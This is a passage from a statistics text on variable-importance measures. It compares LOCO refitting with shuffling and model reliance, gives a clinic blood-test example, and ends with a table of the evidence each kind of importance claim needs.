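LOCO also avoids unrealistic inputs, and Hooker and Mentch recommend both refitting and redrawing for this reason. They describe a variant of refitting that shuffles X instead of deleting it. The new model cannot gain anything from the shuffled column but has as many inputs as the original, which would avoid the change in default settings that probably made an irrelevant covariate look important in the earlier random forest example. On hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it in the trained forest,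 but quite low when they refitted the forest after shuffling.

Model reliance is the better guide when the model will stay as it is. If the clinic keeps using f and its laboratory equipment starts adding independent measurement error with variance 0.5, the squared error rises by 0.5, however small ψ is. If the blood test becomes unavailable and the clinic cannot retrain f, the increase in error depends on what the clinic enters instead. Entering the average test result would raise the error by 1, while entering 0.99Z, the best guess from current blood pressure, would raise it by only 0.0199.

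The table lists the evidence that each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does LOCO supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| X improves the best squared-error prediction from Z | A test of ψ = 0 | Yes, though residual-based tests usually have more power |
| X is worth collecting | The loss of accuracy after retraining without X, compared with the cost of X | Yes, except for the cost |
| This model's output depends on X | Outputs before and after changing X alone | Only if the model's error is below that of the best model without X, or if the outcome is the model's own output |
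| This model ignores X | The model's formula or list of inputs, or no change in output at any value of X | No |
| This model needs accurate values of X | The rise in error after adding realistic measurement error to X | No |
| This model gains accuracy from information that only X contains | Conditional feature importance above zero, with an accurate redraw | No, ψ concerns only the information |
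| The other inputs contain no proxy for X | The accuracy of predicting X from Z | No, a good proxy can make ψ close to zero |
| This model treats groups defined by X alike on average | The average outputs of the groups | No |
| Changing X would change the outcome | An experiment, or causal assumptions about the data | Only with those assumptions |
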